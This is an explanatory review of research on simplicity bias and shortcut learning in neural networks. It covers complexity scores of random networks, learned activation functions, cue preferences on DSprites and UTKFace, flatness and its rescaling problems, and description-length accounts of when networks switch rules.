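The difference between tanh and ReLU suggests that simplicity bias depends on a network's components. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined this with untrained networks that take two continuous inputs between −1 and 1. They drew the weights at random, recorded the output at each point of a 64 × 64 grid, and scored the resulting pattern in three ways:

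- **Frequency.** They broke the pattern down into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave: Σ |f̃(k)|·‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|, where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Smooth patterns score low.
- **Polynomial order.** The calculation is the same, but with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- **Lempel-Ziv complexity.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels, read off the grid column by column, and counted the words in the compression program's dictionary.

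The three scores correlated closely. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations became much more complex as the weights grew or as layers were added. Adding units to each layer made no difference to complexity for any activation.

Looking at a single unit helps explain why the activation matters. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by ten makes its output rise more steeply but doesn't move the point where the rise begins. The same change makes a sine unit oscillate ten times as fast.

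Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues conclude that popular designs have a simplicity bias because of particular components, and that not all neural networks share it.

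They also trained networks to decide whether the remainder, after dividing a sum of integers by a fixed number, falls in a certain range. With a smaller divisor, the correct answer changes more often. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions of the task, but generalised only in the one where the answer changes least often. Some networks with other activations solved all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the values entering each activation. A preference for complexity can therefore help when the intended rule is complex. But some of the activations failed even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target was not enough.

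### Digits beside a coloured band

Teney and colleagues then applied this to a shortcut. They placed a band of uniform colour, a shade of grey, beside each handwritten digit from MNIST. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The shade was proportional to the same number, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. A network could therefore do well either by reading the digit, as intended, or by copying the shade.

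In one of the two test sets, the digit was correlated with the label and the shade was random, and in the other it was the reverse. The networks had two layers of width 64. To vary their complexity, the researchers multiplied the values entering every activation in a network by the same constant α. Larger values of α increased the Lempel-Ziv complexity of untrained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks.

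When α was small, the untrained networks were simple, and they learned to rely on the shade. Networks with an intermediate α learned the digit best. At larger values, performance on the digit fell, most sharply for sine networks, whose initial complexity also rose fastest. Teney and colleagues attribute the peak to the best match between the complexity that the network is biased towards and the complexity of recognising digits.

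The result is evidence that changing the complexity an architecture is biased toward can change which cue it learns. It does not show that the networks following the shade had learned simpler functions, because the researchers measured complexity *before* training. They say that a trained network's complexity increases with its complexity before training, but by an unknown function. Training on complex data can also make a network much more complex. When they trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph, complexity rose during training, and it fell back to its initial level when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer.

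Teney and colleagues treat the complexity before and after training as two effects of the architecture, rather than treating the first as the cause of the second. They base this on another experiment, in which they trained ReLU networks on rapidly changing patterns and then retrained them on slower ones. Traces of the rapid patterns remained at first but disappeared with enough training. Changing α may have further effects, since it also changes how strongly the output responds to each weight update.

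A score well above 0.5 on the digit test does not by itself show that a network has learned to read digits. The paper defines "accuracy" as 1 minus the average absolute error and describes 0.5 as equivalent to chance. But if the ten digits are equally common, a network that always outputs 0.5 scores about 0.72, and one that copies a shade unrelated to the digit scores about 0.63.

### Activation functions learned from data

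Instead of choosing among existing activations, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let an algorithm design new ones. They represented an activation function as a chain of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points, so that it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Start a network with new random weights and train it with the activation function held fixed.
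2. Test the network on separate validation data, and adjust the activation function to reduce the error there.

The finished activation function can replace ReLU in an ordinary training run. The cue it favours depends on the validation data, so the researchers chose that data to steer networks towards one cue or the other.

Their shortcut dataset paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, much like the digit-and-vehicle pictures of Shah and colleagues but with all ten classes of each. In the training images, both parts predicted the label. The researchers designed one activation function using validation images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another using validation images in which only the photograph did. They made two corresponding test sets. The networks were small, with a single layer of 32 units.

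With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. The activation designed for photographs raised that accuracy, and the one designed for digits shifted reliance towards the digit. Even with the photograph activation, accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The gain also depended on stopping training early, because the networks eventually relied mainly on the simpler features. When the researchers replaced CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the activations again led to different best accuracies on the two parts, though the training runs were less distinct.

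This is good evidence that ReLU networks do not have to follow the digit as strongly as they do, but weaker evidence that complexity is the reason. The photograph activation came from a search for accuracy on photographs, which can change many properties of a network besides the complexity of the functions it tends to learn. Teney and colleagues also did not report complexity scores for the networks trained on the joined pictures.

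On other tasks, they measured complexity using *total variation* instead of compression. They took 200 straight paths between training inputs with different labels, with 100 points on each path. For each path, they subtracted the straight line joining the network's outputs at the two ends, then added up how much the remainder rose and fell along the way. They averaged this total over all the paths. A linear function therefore scores zero.

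The clearest differences came from asking networks to output the class of an image as a single number instead of choosing among ten categories. Teney and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the nearest class number was the right one. In networks with four hidden layers, activations learned separately for each dataset gave these accuracies:

| Activation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
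|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Learned for that dataset | 79.7% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.6% |

On these tasks, the networks with learned activations had higher total variation, and accuracy rose with total variation. When the same networks classified inputs into ten categories, learned activations helped little. Activations that started as ReLU stayed close to it and became a smoother version that is already widely used.

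On SVHN, networks with ReLU and with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same total variation, so the learned activations must also have changed something that total variation does not measure. That makes it risky to assume that greater complexity explains the shift towards photographs in the shortcut experiment. Scores from another task could not replace the missing ones, because total variation is not comparable across datasets, whose examples lie at different distances from each other.

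### Choosing inputs for an image network

Nobody can list every possible image. Even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 image were only black or white, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Any compression score for an image network is therefore computed on a sample of images, and the choice of sample can determine the result.

For the digits with a coloured band, *Neural Redshift* evaluated the network at random corners of the input space and at evenly spaced points on the lines between them. At a corner, every pixel has either its lowest or its highest value, so a randomly chosen corner looks like static, with no recognisable digit or uniform band. The score therefore describes how the network's output varies over such images, which may differ from how it varies over digits. The paper found that reading a two-dimensional grid in a spiral or a zigzag made little difference to the score,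 but this does not test the choice of points in higher dimensions.

Using the training images instead creates a different problem if the data are perfectly biased. The colour rule and the digit rule then agree on the label of every training image, so their lists of answers get the same compression score, whatever order the images appear in.

The two rules give different answers on unbiased images, but their scores depend heavily on the order of the images. Suppose we take 1,000 images in random order, each showing a 0 or a 1 in red or green, with all four combinations equally common. Both rules produce random-looking lists of answers that can't be compressed much, so their scores will be about equal. If we sort the images by colour, the colour rule produces a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s and gets a very low score, while the digit rule's answers still look random. Sorting by digit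 reverses the result.

With Boolean inputs, numerical order avoids some of this arbitrariness because each position in the list identifies the input, whereas a position in a shuffled list of images does not. Compressing only the answers ignores the images, so the score cannot reflect that colour is easier to compute from pixels than digit shape is. Frequency and total variation use the distances between inputs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure intended to avoid relying on carefully controlled datasets, as earlier ones did. But pixel distance is itself a choice of language, and two images of the same digit in different handwriting can be further apart than images of two different digits.

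## Model size and flatness, tested on colour, scale, shape and orientation

Compression scores are based on a network's outputs. Researchers can also study its parameters, measuring how many the network needs to follow a cue and how far they can move before it stops following that cue. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured both for the same cues in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They concluded that networks prefer cues with low Kolmogorov complexity because solutions that follow them take up more of the parameter space. Later work has tested parts of this argument.

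### A training set on which every cue works

DSprites is a collection of small computer-drawn images, each with one simple object on a black background. The object's shape, scale, orientation and position vary, and Scimeca and colleagues added colour. They chose three classes each of colour, scale, shape and orientation, numbered 1 to 3. In the training set the numbers always match, so an image labelled 2 has colour 2, scale 2, shape 2 and orientation 2. They call this the *diagonal* set because its images lie on the diagonal of a grid of all combinations. Position varies at random, so it does not predict the label.

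The full grid has 3^4 = 81 combinations, and the training set contains three of them. A rule can give any of three answers to each of the other 78, so 3^78 rules (about 10^37) fit the training data perfectly, but only four of them follow a single cue.

The out-of-distribution test uses *off-diagonal* images, such as one with colour 2 and shape 1, and checks which cue's number the network reports. With K cues and L classes, the score for cue k is

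acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) · Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k],

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations and i_k is the number of cue k in each. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because another cue matches the colour in a third of the combinations. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) later used the same design to train and test groups of networks.

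Scimeca and colleagues also applied the design to UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, with two classes for each. They trained three kinds of network on the diagonal sets, ten times each from different random starts:

| Network | DSprites | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | Colour near 100%, the rest at 33.3% | Ethnicity, then gender, then age, with more variation between runs |
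| ResNet20 (convolutional) | Colour near 100%, with slight use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order | Ethnicity, then gender, then age |
| Vision Transformer | Colour near 100%, the rest at 33.3% | Ethnicity, then gender, then age |

When the researchers left colour out of the matching cues, the networks preferred scale, and when they left out ethnicity, the networks preferred gender. The researchers took the agreement between architectures as a sign that the preference depends only on the cues. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three networks that all received the same pixels, because an architecture can rule out a shortcut altogether, as the stars and moons example showed.

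On UTKFace, no single labelled cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal images. Scimeca and colleagues suspected an unlabelled cue, but a mixture of the known cues could also produce this pattern. For example, a network that takes a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity is always right on the diagonal but scores only 75% for each cue on the full grid.

### The smallest network that memorises a cue

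To measure a cue's complexity, Scimeca and colleagues started from a definition by Achille and colleagues, in which the complexity of a task is that of the simplest model that fits its labels:

K(task) = min { K(f) : the loss of f is below δ }.

They used the number of parameters in f in place of its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), and considered only ResNet20 networks with different numbers of channels (the filters in each layer). They looked for the smallest such network that could learn a cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Ranking the cues by the size of this network gives the same order as ranking them by preference: it had 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

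The gaps are wide enough that the ranking probably holds for this family of networks, but the numbers are rough. Up to shape, each is nearly four times the one before. Doubling a convolutional layer's input and output channels quadruples its weights, so the researchers may have doubled the width each time, in which case the true minimum could be well below the reported figure. The method also finds only the smallest network that training can fit, and a smaller one might exist.

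A parameter count is also a poor stand-in for program length. It doesn't measure how precisely each weight must be set, and it depends heavily on the architecture. For example, a convolutional network is well suited to colour but less suited to orientation, even though a short program could measure the angle of a single object on a black background.

This score describes a cue rather than a trained network, so it can't distinguish a trained ResNet20 that follows colour from one of the same size that follows shape. Scimeca and colleagues also computed it only for DSprites, so they have no complexity estimate for ethnicity, which they describe as a simple cue.

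### The room around a solution

The flatness measures do apply to trained networks. The idea that a flat solution is a simple one goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. A flat solution takes fewer bits to write down because its weights can be stated less precisely. A weight that can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without harming the fit needs fewer digits than one that must lie between 0.499 and 0.501.

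Scimeca and colleagues examined the parameter space around ResNet20 solutions in several ways. To draw a *loss surface*, they moved the trained parameters by different amounts along two random directions and plotted the loss on the diagonal set. The surface was wide and flat around the colour solution but formed a narrower valley around the orientation solution. On UTKFace, the surface was only slightly flatter for ethnicity than for age.

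A plot of two directions leaves out nearly all the others, so they also estimated the average curvature over 100 random directions:

κ ≈ (1/ε²) · [average of L(θ + εr) − L(θ)],

where θ is the trained parameters, r is a random direction of length 1 and ε is a small step. On DSprites, the score for orientation rose quickly as ε grew, and the other cues had smoother surroundings. On UTKFace, gender had the steepest surroundings of the three cues, even though the networks preferred it to age.

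The *basin of attraction* test works as follows:

1. Take a network that follows one cue, such as shape.
2. Add a random change of a given size to its parameters.
3. Train it again on the diagonal set for 50 epochs (passes through the data).
4. Test which cue it now follows.
5. Repeat with larger changes, and record the size at which the network stops following the original cue.

Networks that started near the colour solution returned to colour even after large changes. Those that started near shape, scale or orientation moved to colour as the change grew. The colour result adds little to the preference experiment, because a large enough random change is like training from scratch, which leads to colour anyway. The comparison between the other three cues is more informative, and their order was shape, scale, orientation. On UTKFace the order was ethnicity, gender, age, although the retrained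 networks did not settle on a clear cue within 50 epochs.

For DSprites, the results are:

| Cue | Preference | Parameters needed to memorise it | Size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1,200 | 1st |
| Scale | 2nd | 4,600 | 3rd |
| Shape | 3rd | 17,600 | 2nd |
| Orientation | 4th | More than 273,000 | 4th |

Parameter count and basin size give opposite orders for scale and shape. Scale needs about a quarter as many parameters as shape, and networks prefer it, but shape has the larger basin. Predicting from basin size alone would therefore give the wrong preference for this pair. Scimeca and colleagues say that the basins "largely" follow the preference order, which is fair for the most and least preferred cues.

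The basin test also measures a distance, and it is hard to infer a volume from that. If two basins were balls in 273,000 dimensions and one had a radius 1% larger, its volume would be more than 10^1,000 times as large. Small errors in the distance could therefore change the volume ranking completely. Real basins also need not be ball-shaped.

Finally, Scimeca and colleagues joined pairs of solutions by *zero-loss paths*, curves through parameter space along which the loss on the diagonal set stays near zero. Given two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂, the path is

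θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The researchers keep both ends fixed and adjust the middle point θ₁₂ until every network along the curve fits the diagonal data. Somewhere along it, the networks must switch from one cue to the other. Between colour and orientation, they followed colour until close to the orientation end. Between ethnicity and gender, they followed ethnicity for more of the curve. The researchers take a longer stretch as evidence that a cue has more solutions, but one curve samples very little of such a large space, and a different middle point could move the switch.

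Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested such paths on larger networks. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a location set by the label, and trained some networks with the box and some without. Curved low-loss paths joined networks that relied on the box to networks that ignored it, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's. They also proved that a large enough network always has some low-loss path between two solutions that use different cues, so the existence of a path doesn't show whether two solutions use the same cues. The curved paths also depend on the data used to find them, so any measurement of where the switch occurs depends on that choice of data too.

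Scimeca and colleagues connect their results to complexity through Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound on how often random parameters compute a complex function. But complexity is not the only possible explanation. When cues are equally predictive, the preference could reflect how easy each cue is to extract, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls availability. A cue may be easy to extract for reasons unrelated to description length. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace shortcut learning to the training loss and its gradients. They find that ordinary training takes a shortcut even when the intended feature already determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information.

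### Solutions that biased training does not find

Networks trained on the diagonal set almost always follow colour, so this training doesn't produce an orientation solution to examine. Scimeca and colleagues therefore trained one network per cue on the full grid, where the label matches that cue alone. They did this for colour too, so that every network had the same amount of data. They then measured the loss around each network on the diagonal set.

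This treats the cues fairly, but it changes the comparison, because the colour network in the plots was trained on the full grid rather than on the biased diagonal set. Any reliance on shape lowers a colour network's accuracy on the full grid but not on the diagonal set, so the two kinds of training may lead to different parts of the parameter space, even if both networks follow colour.

There is evidence that the amount of training data affects flatness. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of the same dataset. They then estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network by moving its parameters in 500 random directions until the loss on one small fraction of the data passed a threshold. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained only on that small fraction had the largest volumes. Networks trained on more data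 also fitted the small fraction and did much better on new images, but their low-loss regions were smaller and sharper. The pattern failed in some cases on two other tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and modular arithmetic.

If the same holds for cues, networks trained on the full grid are likely to look sharper on the diagonal loss than networks trained on the diagonal set, whichever cue they follow. The plots therefore support only the claim that the orientation solutions found by unbiased training are sharper than the colour solutions it finds. There could be flatter orientation solutions that it doesn't find. The orientation network may also have fitted its data less well, since none of the networks in the memorisation test learned the orientation labels to within 1% error. If so, some of the difference in shape between the two surfaces would come from the incomplete fit.

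### The same test on question answering

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, repeated the loss-surface test with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had to find the answer to a question in a passage. They trained the models on examples where three shortcuts all worked: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name or number of the right type. They then tested the models on examples where only one shortcut worked. Both models did best when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, but they also used the other two to some extent.

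To plot the loss surfaces, the researchers trained separate models on examples where only one shortcut worked, then plotted the loss on examples where all three worked. The preferred shortcut tended to lie in a flatter and deeper region. The same was true in multiple-choice tests, where the models preferred options containing a particular word over options that shared many words with the passage.

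This extends the finding to another kind of data and model, but the evidence is again a visual comparison of plots in two random directions, and the comparison models again came from different training data. A numerical measure gave partly different results. Shinoda and colleagues estimated how many bits it takes to learn the labels when one shortcut is available. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, a standard set of questions, the preferred first-sentence shortcut took 4.22 kilobits, more than the 3.73 for word matching. In the other comparisons they report, the preferred shortcut took the fewest bits.

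In the multiple-choice tests, the models also relied more on shared words early in training, and on the particular word only later. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but different pretrained weights, and it did better where none of the three shortcuts worked. So the starting parameters, as well as the cues, affect which rules a network learns.

### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

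A more basic problem with many flatness scores is that a network with ReLU units can be made as sharp as you like without changing any of its outputs, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed.

A network with two weights is enough to see why. Let

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x),

and suppose there is one training example, x = 1 with the correct output 1. The loss is the squared error, which for positive w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly. All these pairs also compute the same function, max(0, x), for every input. We can write them as w₁ = α and w₂ = 1/α for any positive α.

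The sharpness comes from the second derivatives of the loss, which together form a matrix called the Hessian. At these solutions it is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2/α² | 2 |
| w₂ | 2 | 2α² |

The sum of its diagonal entries, the trace, is 2(α² + 1/α²). This is a common sharpness score, and here it also equals the curvature in the steepest direction. Three of the solutions compare as follows:

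| w₁ | w₂ | Function | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₁ | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | max(0, x) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | max(0, x) | 0.0001 | 1 | 200.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | max(0, x) | 1 | 0.0001 | 200.02 |

So the same function can have a sharpness of 4 or 200, depending only on the relative sizes of the network's weights. If a colour network had a sharpness of 4 and a shape network had a sharpness of 40, rescaling the colour network's weights could make it sharper than the shape network without changing its outputs.

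This objection applies to the curvature score of Scimeca and colleagues, which they prove approximates the trace of the Hessian up to a constant factor for small steps. Their basin test has a similar weakness, because a random change of size 0.1 barely affects a weight of 10 but can double a weight of 0.1.

Volume has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that in such a network, every solution with nonzero layers lies in a connected region of nearly constant loss whose volume is infinite. In the example, that region is a band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which gets thinner but never ends, and its area is infinite. The claim that colour solutions take up more of the parameter space than orientation solutions therefore requires a rule for weighting different parts of the space. One option, which Fan and colleagues credit to Scherlis and colleagues, is to weight each region by the probability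 that the random starting parameters fall in it.

Rescaling is less of a problem for the precision argument for flatness than for the scores. If you change w₁ = w₂ = 1 to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, you must state w₂ ten times more precisely but can state w₁ ten times less precisely, so the total number of digits stays about the same. The trace doesn't reflect this trade-off because the steepest directions dominate it.

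One reply to the objection is that training may never produce badly unbalanced networks. The model in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) has equally good solutions of widely varying sharpness, some arbitrarily sharp, but stochastic gradient descent always reaches solutions with one particular sharpness. If real networks behave similarly, it makes sense to compare networks of the same design trained in the same way. But the model is simplified, chosen because it can be solved exactly. Two networks trained on different cues could also differ in how their layers are balanced, so the comparison would require checking for this.

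### Scores that survive rescaling

Another reply is to change the score, most simply by making each change to a weight proportional to that weight. If you raise w₂ by 10% instead of by 0.1, all three solutions in the table give an output of 1.1 and a loss of 0.01. Fan and colleagues similarly scale their random directions by the size of the weights in each filter.

Researchers have also built the correction into the score itself:

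- *Relative flatness* multiplies the second derivatives by the weights they refer to. For w₂ in the example, this gives w₂² · 2α² = (1/α²) · 2α² = 2, whatever α is. In practice, researchers compute it for one layer, usually the last.
- The *Fisher–Rao norm* multiplies each weight by the gradient for that weight. Making a weight ten times larger makes its gradient ten times smaller, so the product stays the same.
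- *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) changes how distance is measured. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which counts two settings of the parameters as close when they give similar predictions.

These scores stay the same when a network's weights are rescaled without changing its function, as any measure of a function's simplicity must. Recent results are mixed on whether different values reflect a difference in simplicity. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm to compare image networks trained with and without common forms of regularisation, such as weight decay and altered copies of the training images. The regularised networks were often sharper, yet they made fewer errors on new images and coped better with corrupted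 ones. Even networks trained with SAM, a method designed to find flat solutions, often ended up sharper than networks trained without it. The relationship between flatness and generalisation varied with the training conditions, and among unregularised networks, flatter ones tended to generalise better.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023, *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*) had already found two-layer ReLU networks that are as flat as possible and still fail on new data. Both results make it harder to use good generalisation as evidence that a flatness score tracks simplicity. Flatness and simplicity could still be linked, since a simple rule can be the wrong one.

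Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, which would support reading sharp orientation solutions as complex. However, they use complexity to interpret their sharpness results and do not measure it separately in the image networks. Their most direct evidence comes from small two-class problems in which they moved the classes closer together. Networks that needed a tighter boundary were sharper, even when they classified every new example correctly.

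Tightness could also explain some of the differences between cues in DSprites. The colours are distinct, with no shades between red and blue. The orientation classes are neighbouring ranges of angles, so two objects on either side of a cut look almost the same but need different labels. A network that follows orientation has to place its boundaries in these narrow gaps, and small changes to its weights will push some images across. The orientation solution could therefore be sharp partly because of where the researchers divided the angles. Leaving wide gaps between the ranges would test this, since the rule for finding an object's angle would stay just as complicated.

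## Bits needed to learn a rule, tested on coloured and watermarked digits

Some argue that flat solutions are simple because their weights take fewer bits to write down. *Description length* measures that number of bits, which flatness scores do not. Errors on the labels also add to the description length, so simplicity and accuracy are measured on the same scale, and we can calculate when a more complicated rule is worth its extra length.

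### Model bits and label bits

The two-part description length counts the bits Alice needs to send Bob a model and then the labels of N images he already has. Once both have the model, a label to which it gives a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of 0.95 costs 0.07 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.05 costs 4.3 bits. For a model f, the total is

L(f) + Σ −log₂ f(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(f) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the sum runs over the N labels.

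Marty and colleagues average this total over datasets of size N. Each label then costs H bits, for randomness in the labels that no model can remove, plus D(f) excess bits, because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every model, so we can leave it out when comparing them:

cost(f) = L(f) + N·D(f).

On a graph of cost against N, each rule is a straight line that starts at L and has slope D. If rule 1 is shorter and rule 2 fits better, the lines cross at

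N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

For example, a shortcut might take 200 bits and leave 0.3 excess bits per label, while the intended rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves none. For N labels, the shortcut needs 200 + 0.3N bits in total and the intended rule needs 2,000, so the totals are equal at N = 1,800/0.3 = 6,000. The shortcut needs far fewer bits than the intended rule with 1,000 labels (500 bits), but more with 20,000 (6,200 bits). Up to about 285 labels, using no rule and sending each yes-or-no label as one bit takes the fewest bits.

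An excess of 0.3 bits corresponds to a shortcut that is wrong on about 5% of images. With the lengths of both rules fixed, the crossing point depends on how common these exceptions are:

| Images on which the shortcut is wrong | Excess bits per label | Intended rule becomes cheaper at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 2,200 labels |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3,800 labels |
| 5% | 0.29 | 6,300 labels |
| 1% | 0.08 | 22,300 labels |
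| None | 0 | Never |

If networks behave like this ideal compressor, whether they prefer the simpler rule depends on the size of the dataset, except when the data is perfectly biased.

### Sending a network without sending its weights

L(f) is hard to calculate for a neural network. Writing out a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, while the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits with no model at all. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, got around this with *prequential coding*, in which Alice never sends the weights:

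1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the training algorithm and every random choice it will make, including the starting weights.
2. Alice sends the first few labels without a model.
3. Alice and Bob each train the network on all the labels sent so far, which gives them identical networks.
4. Alice uses this network to encode the next label, at a cost of −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

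Bob can then train on the full dataset and get the final network at no further cost. If fᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 labels, the message has a total length of

L_preq = Σ −log₂ fᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ).

With this method, Blier and Ollivier compressed the 60,000 MNIST training labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100, and the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits. A large network can memorise random labels, but the method cannot compress them, because earlier random labels do not help predict later ones.

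The total code length depends on how well the network learns from small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that finished with the shortest code did worse than uniform guessing at first because it overfitted. After 1,000 labels it was encoding new ones in fewer bits than guessing would, but its total code length didn't catch up with that of guessing until 5,000 labels.

Retraining the network for every new label would take 60,000 training runs on MNIST, so researchers retrain it only at certain dataset sizes and use each network to encode a whole block of labels. Marty and colleagues make the blocks exponentially longer as the dataset grows, because the loss changes fastest at the start. If more data improves predictions, this approximation somewhat overstates the total number of bits, because the network that encodes the end of a block was not trained on the beginning of it.

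### The area above the final loss

The prequential total includes both the cost of learning the rule and the cost of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. To separate them, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost with the final network f_N from the start:

L(f_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ fᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ f_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

If we plot the bits per label against the number of labels seen so far, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The following learning curve would give the shortcut in the example its 200 bits:

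| Labels | Bits per label | Bits above the final 0.3 | Contribution to the model's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 70 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 201–600 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 601 onwards | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

For 1,000 labels, the prequential total is 100 + 80 + 200 + 120 = 500 bits, which equals the two-part code length of 200 + 0.3 × 1,000 bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call it heuristic to treat this area as the length of the model, because every bit of the message encodes a label and none directly describes the weights. However, they prove that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce. According to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*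 (2024), the total approximates the joint complexity of the data and the model only when prequential coding compresses the two together well. A network that learns inefficiently will therefore make a rule look longer than it is.

The result also depends on which final loss we subtract. Yang and colleagues use the final network's loss on its own training labels, while *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's loss on new examples. For a network that has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, subtracting the training loss gives about 1,000 bits, and subtracting the loss on new examples gives about zero. The loss on new examples is better for comparing rules, because the two-part formula already counts exceptions separately, and subtracting the training loss would include memorised exceptions in the rule's length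 as well. Marty and colleagues also measure their losses on held-out images.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules at the dataset sizes this accounting predicts. They used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits than MNIST, and had networks classify whether each digit was at least 5. They could flip some of the labels to make the digit a less reliable cue.

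Each image also belongs to one of two *environments*. In the first, green goes with the label for small digits and red with the label for large ones, and in the second the colours are swapped. Colour alone predicts the label only if one environment is more common. In some versions, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge is a watermark. Each environment has its own set of random patterns, so a network that has memorised them can identify the environment and then work out the exact label from the colour. When the environments are equally common, neither the watermark nor the colour is useful without the other, like the two inputs of XOR.

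They examined two scenarios in detail. The excess bits below follow from the error rates.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone predicts the label | 75% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Digit predicts the label | 100% of the time | 85% of the time |
| Watermark patterns | None | 50 per environment |
| Simpler rule | Colour (0.81 excess bits) | Digit (0.61 excess bits) |
| More complex rule | Digit (0 excess bits) | Watermark with colour (0 excess bits) |
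| Expected effect of more data | Removes the shortcut | Brings the shortcut in |

To estimate the length of each rule, the researchers made a separate dataset in which they shuffled everything except the relevant feature, so that a network could learn only from that feature. They trained new networks on increasing amounts of this data and measured the area above the final loss. All the networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

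They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, because a rough version of a rule can take fewer total bits than the finished one. In the learning-curve table, the network trained on 200 labels has a loss of 0.5 bits. The area above that level is only 80 bits, so this network takes 80 + 0.5N bits in total, which is fewer than the finished shortcut takes up to N = 600. For each dataset size, they predict that a network will use the cue behind the candidate with the lowest total.

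The researchers then trained ordinary networks on the original data and, like Shah and colleagues, shuffled one cue at a time across the test images. They measured how much accuracy dropped and defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which the drop for one cue overtook the drop for the other.

In scenario A, networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on the digit when it was large. In scenario B, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, and networks relied on the watermark at larger ones. Across all settings tested, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Doubling every prediction would leave this correlation unchanged, but the researchers also report that the points lie close to the line where the two are equal. The real networks switched gradually, presumably because they could combine cues, whereas each candidate used only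 one rule.

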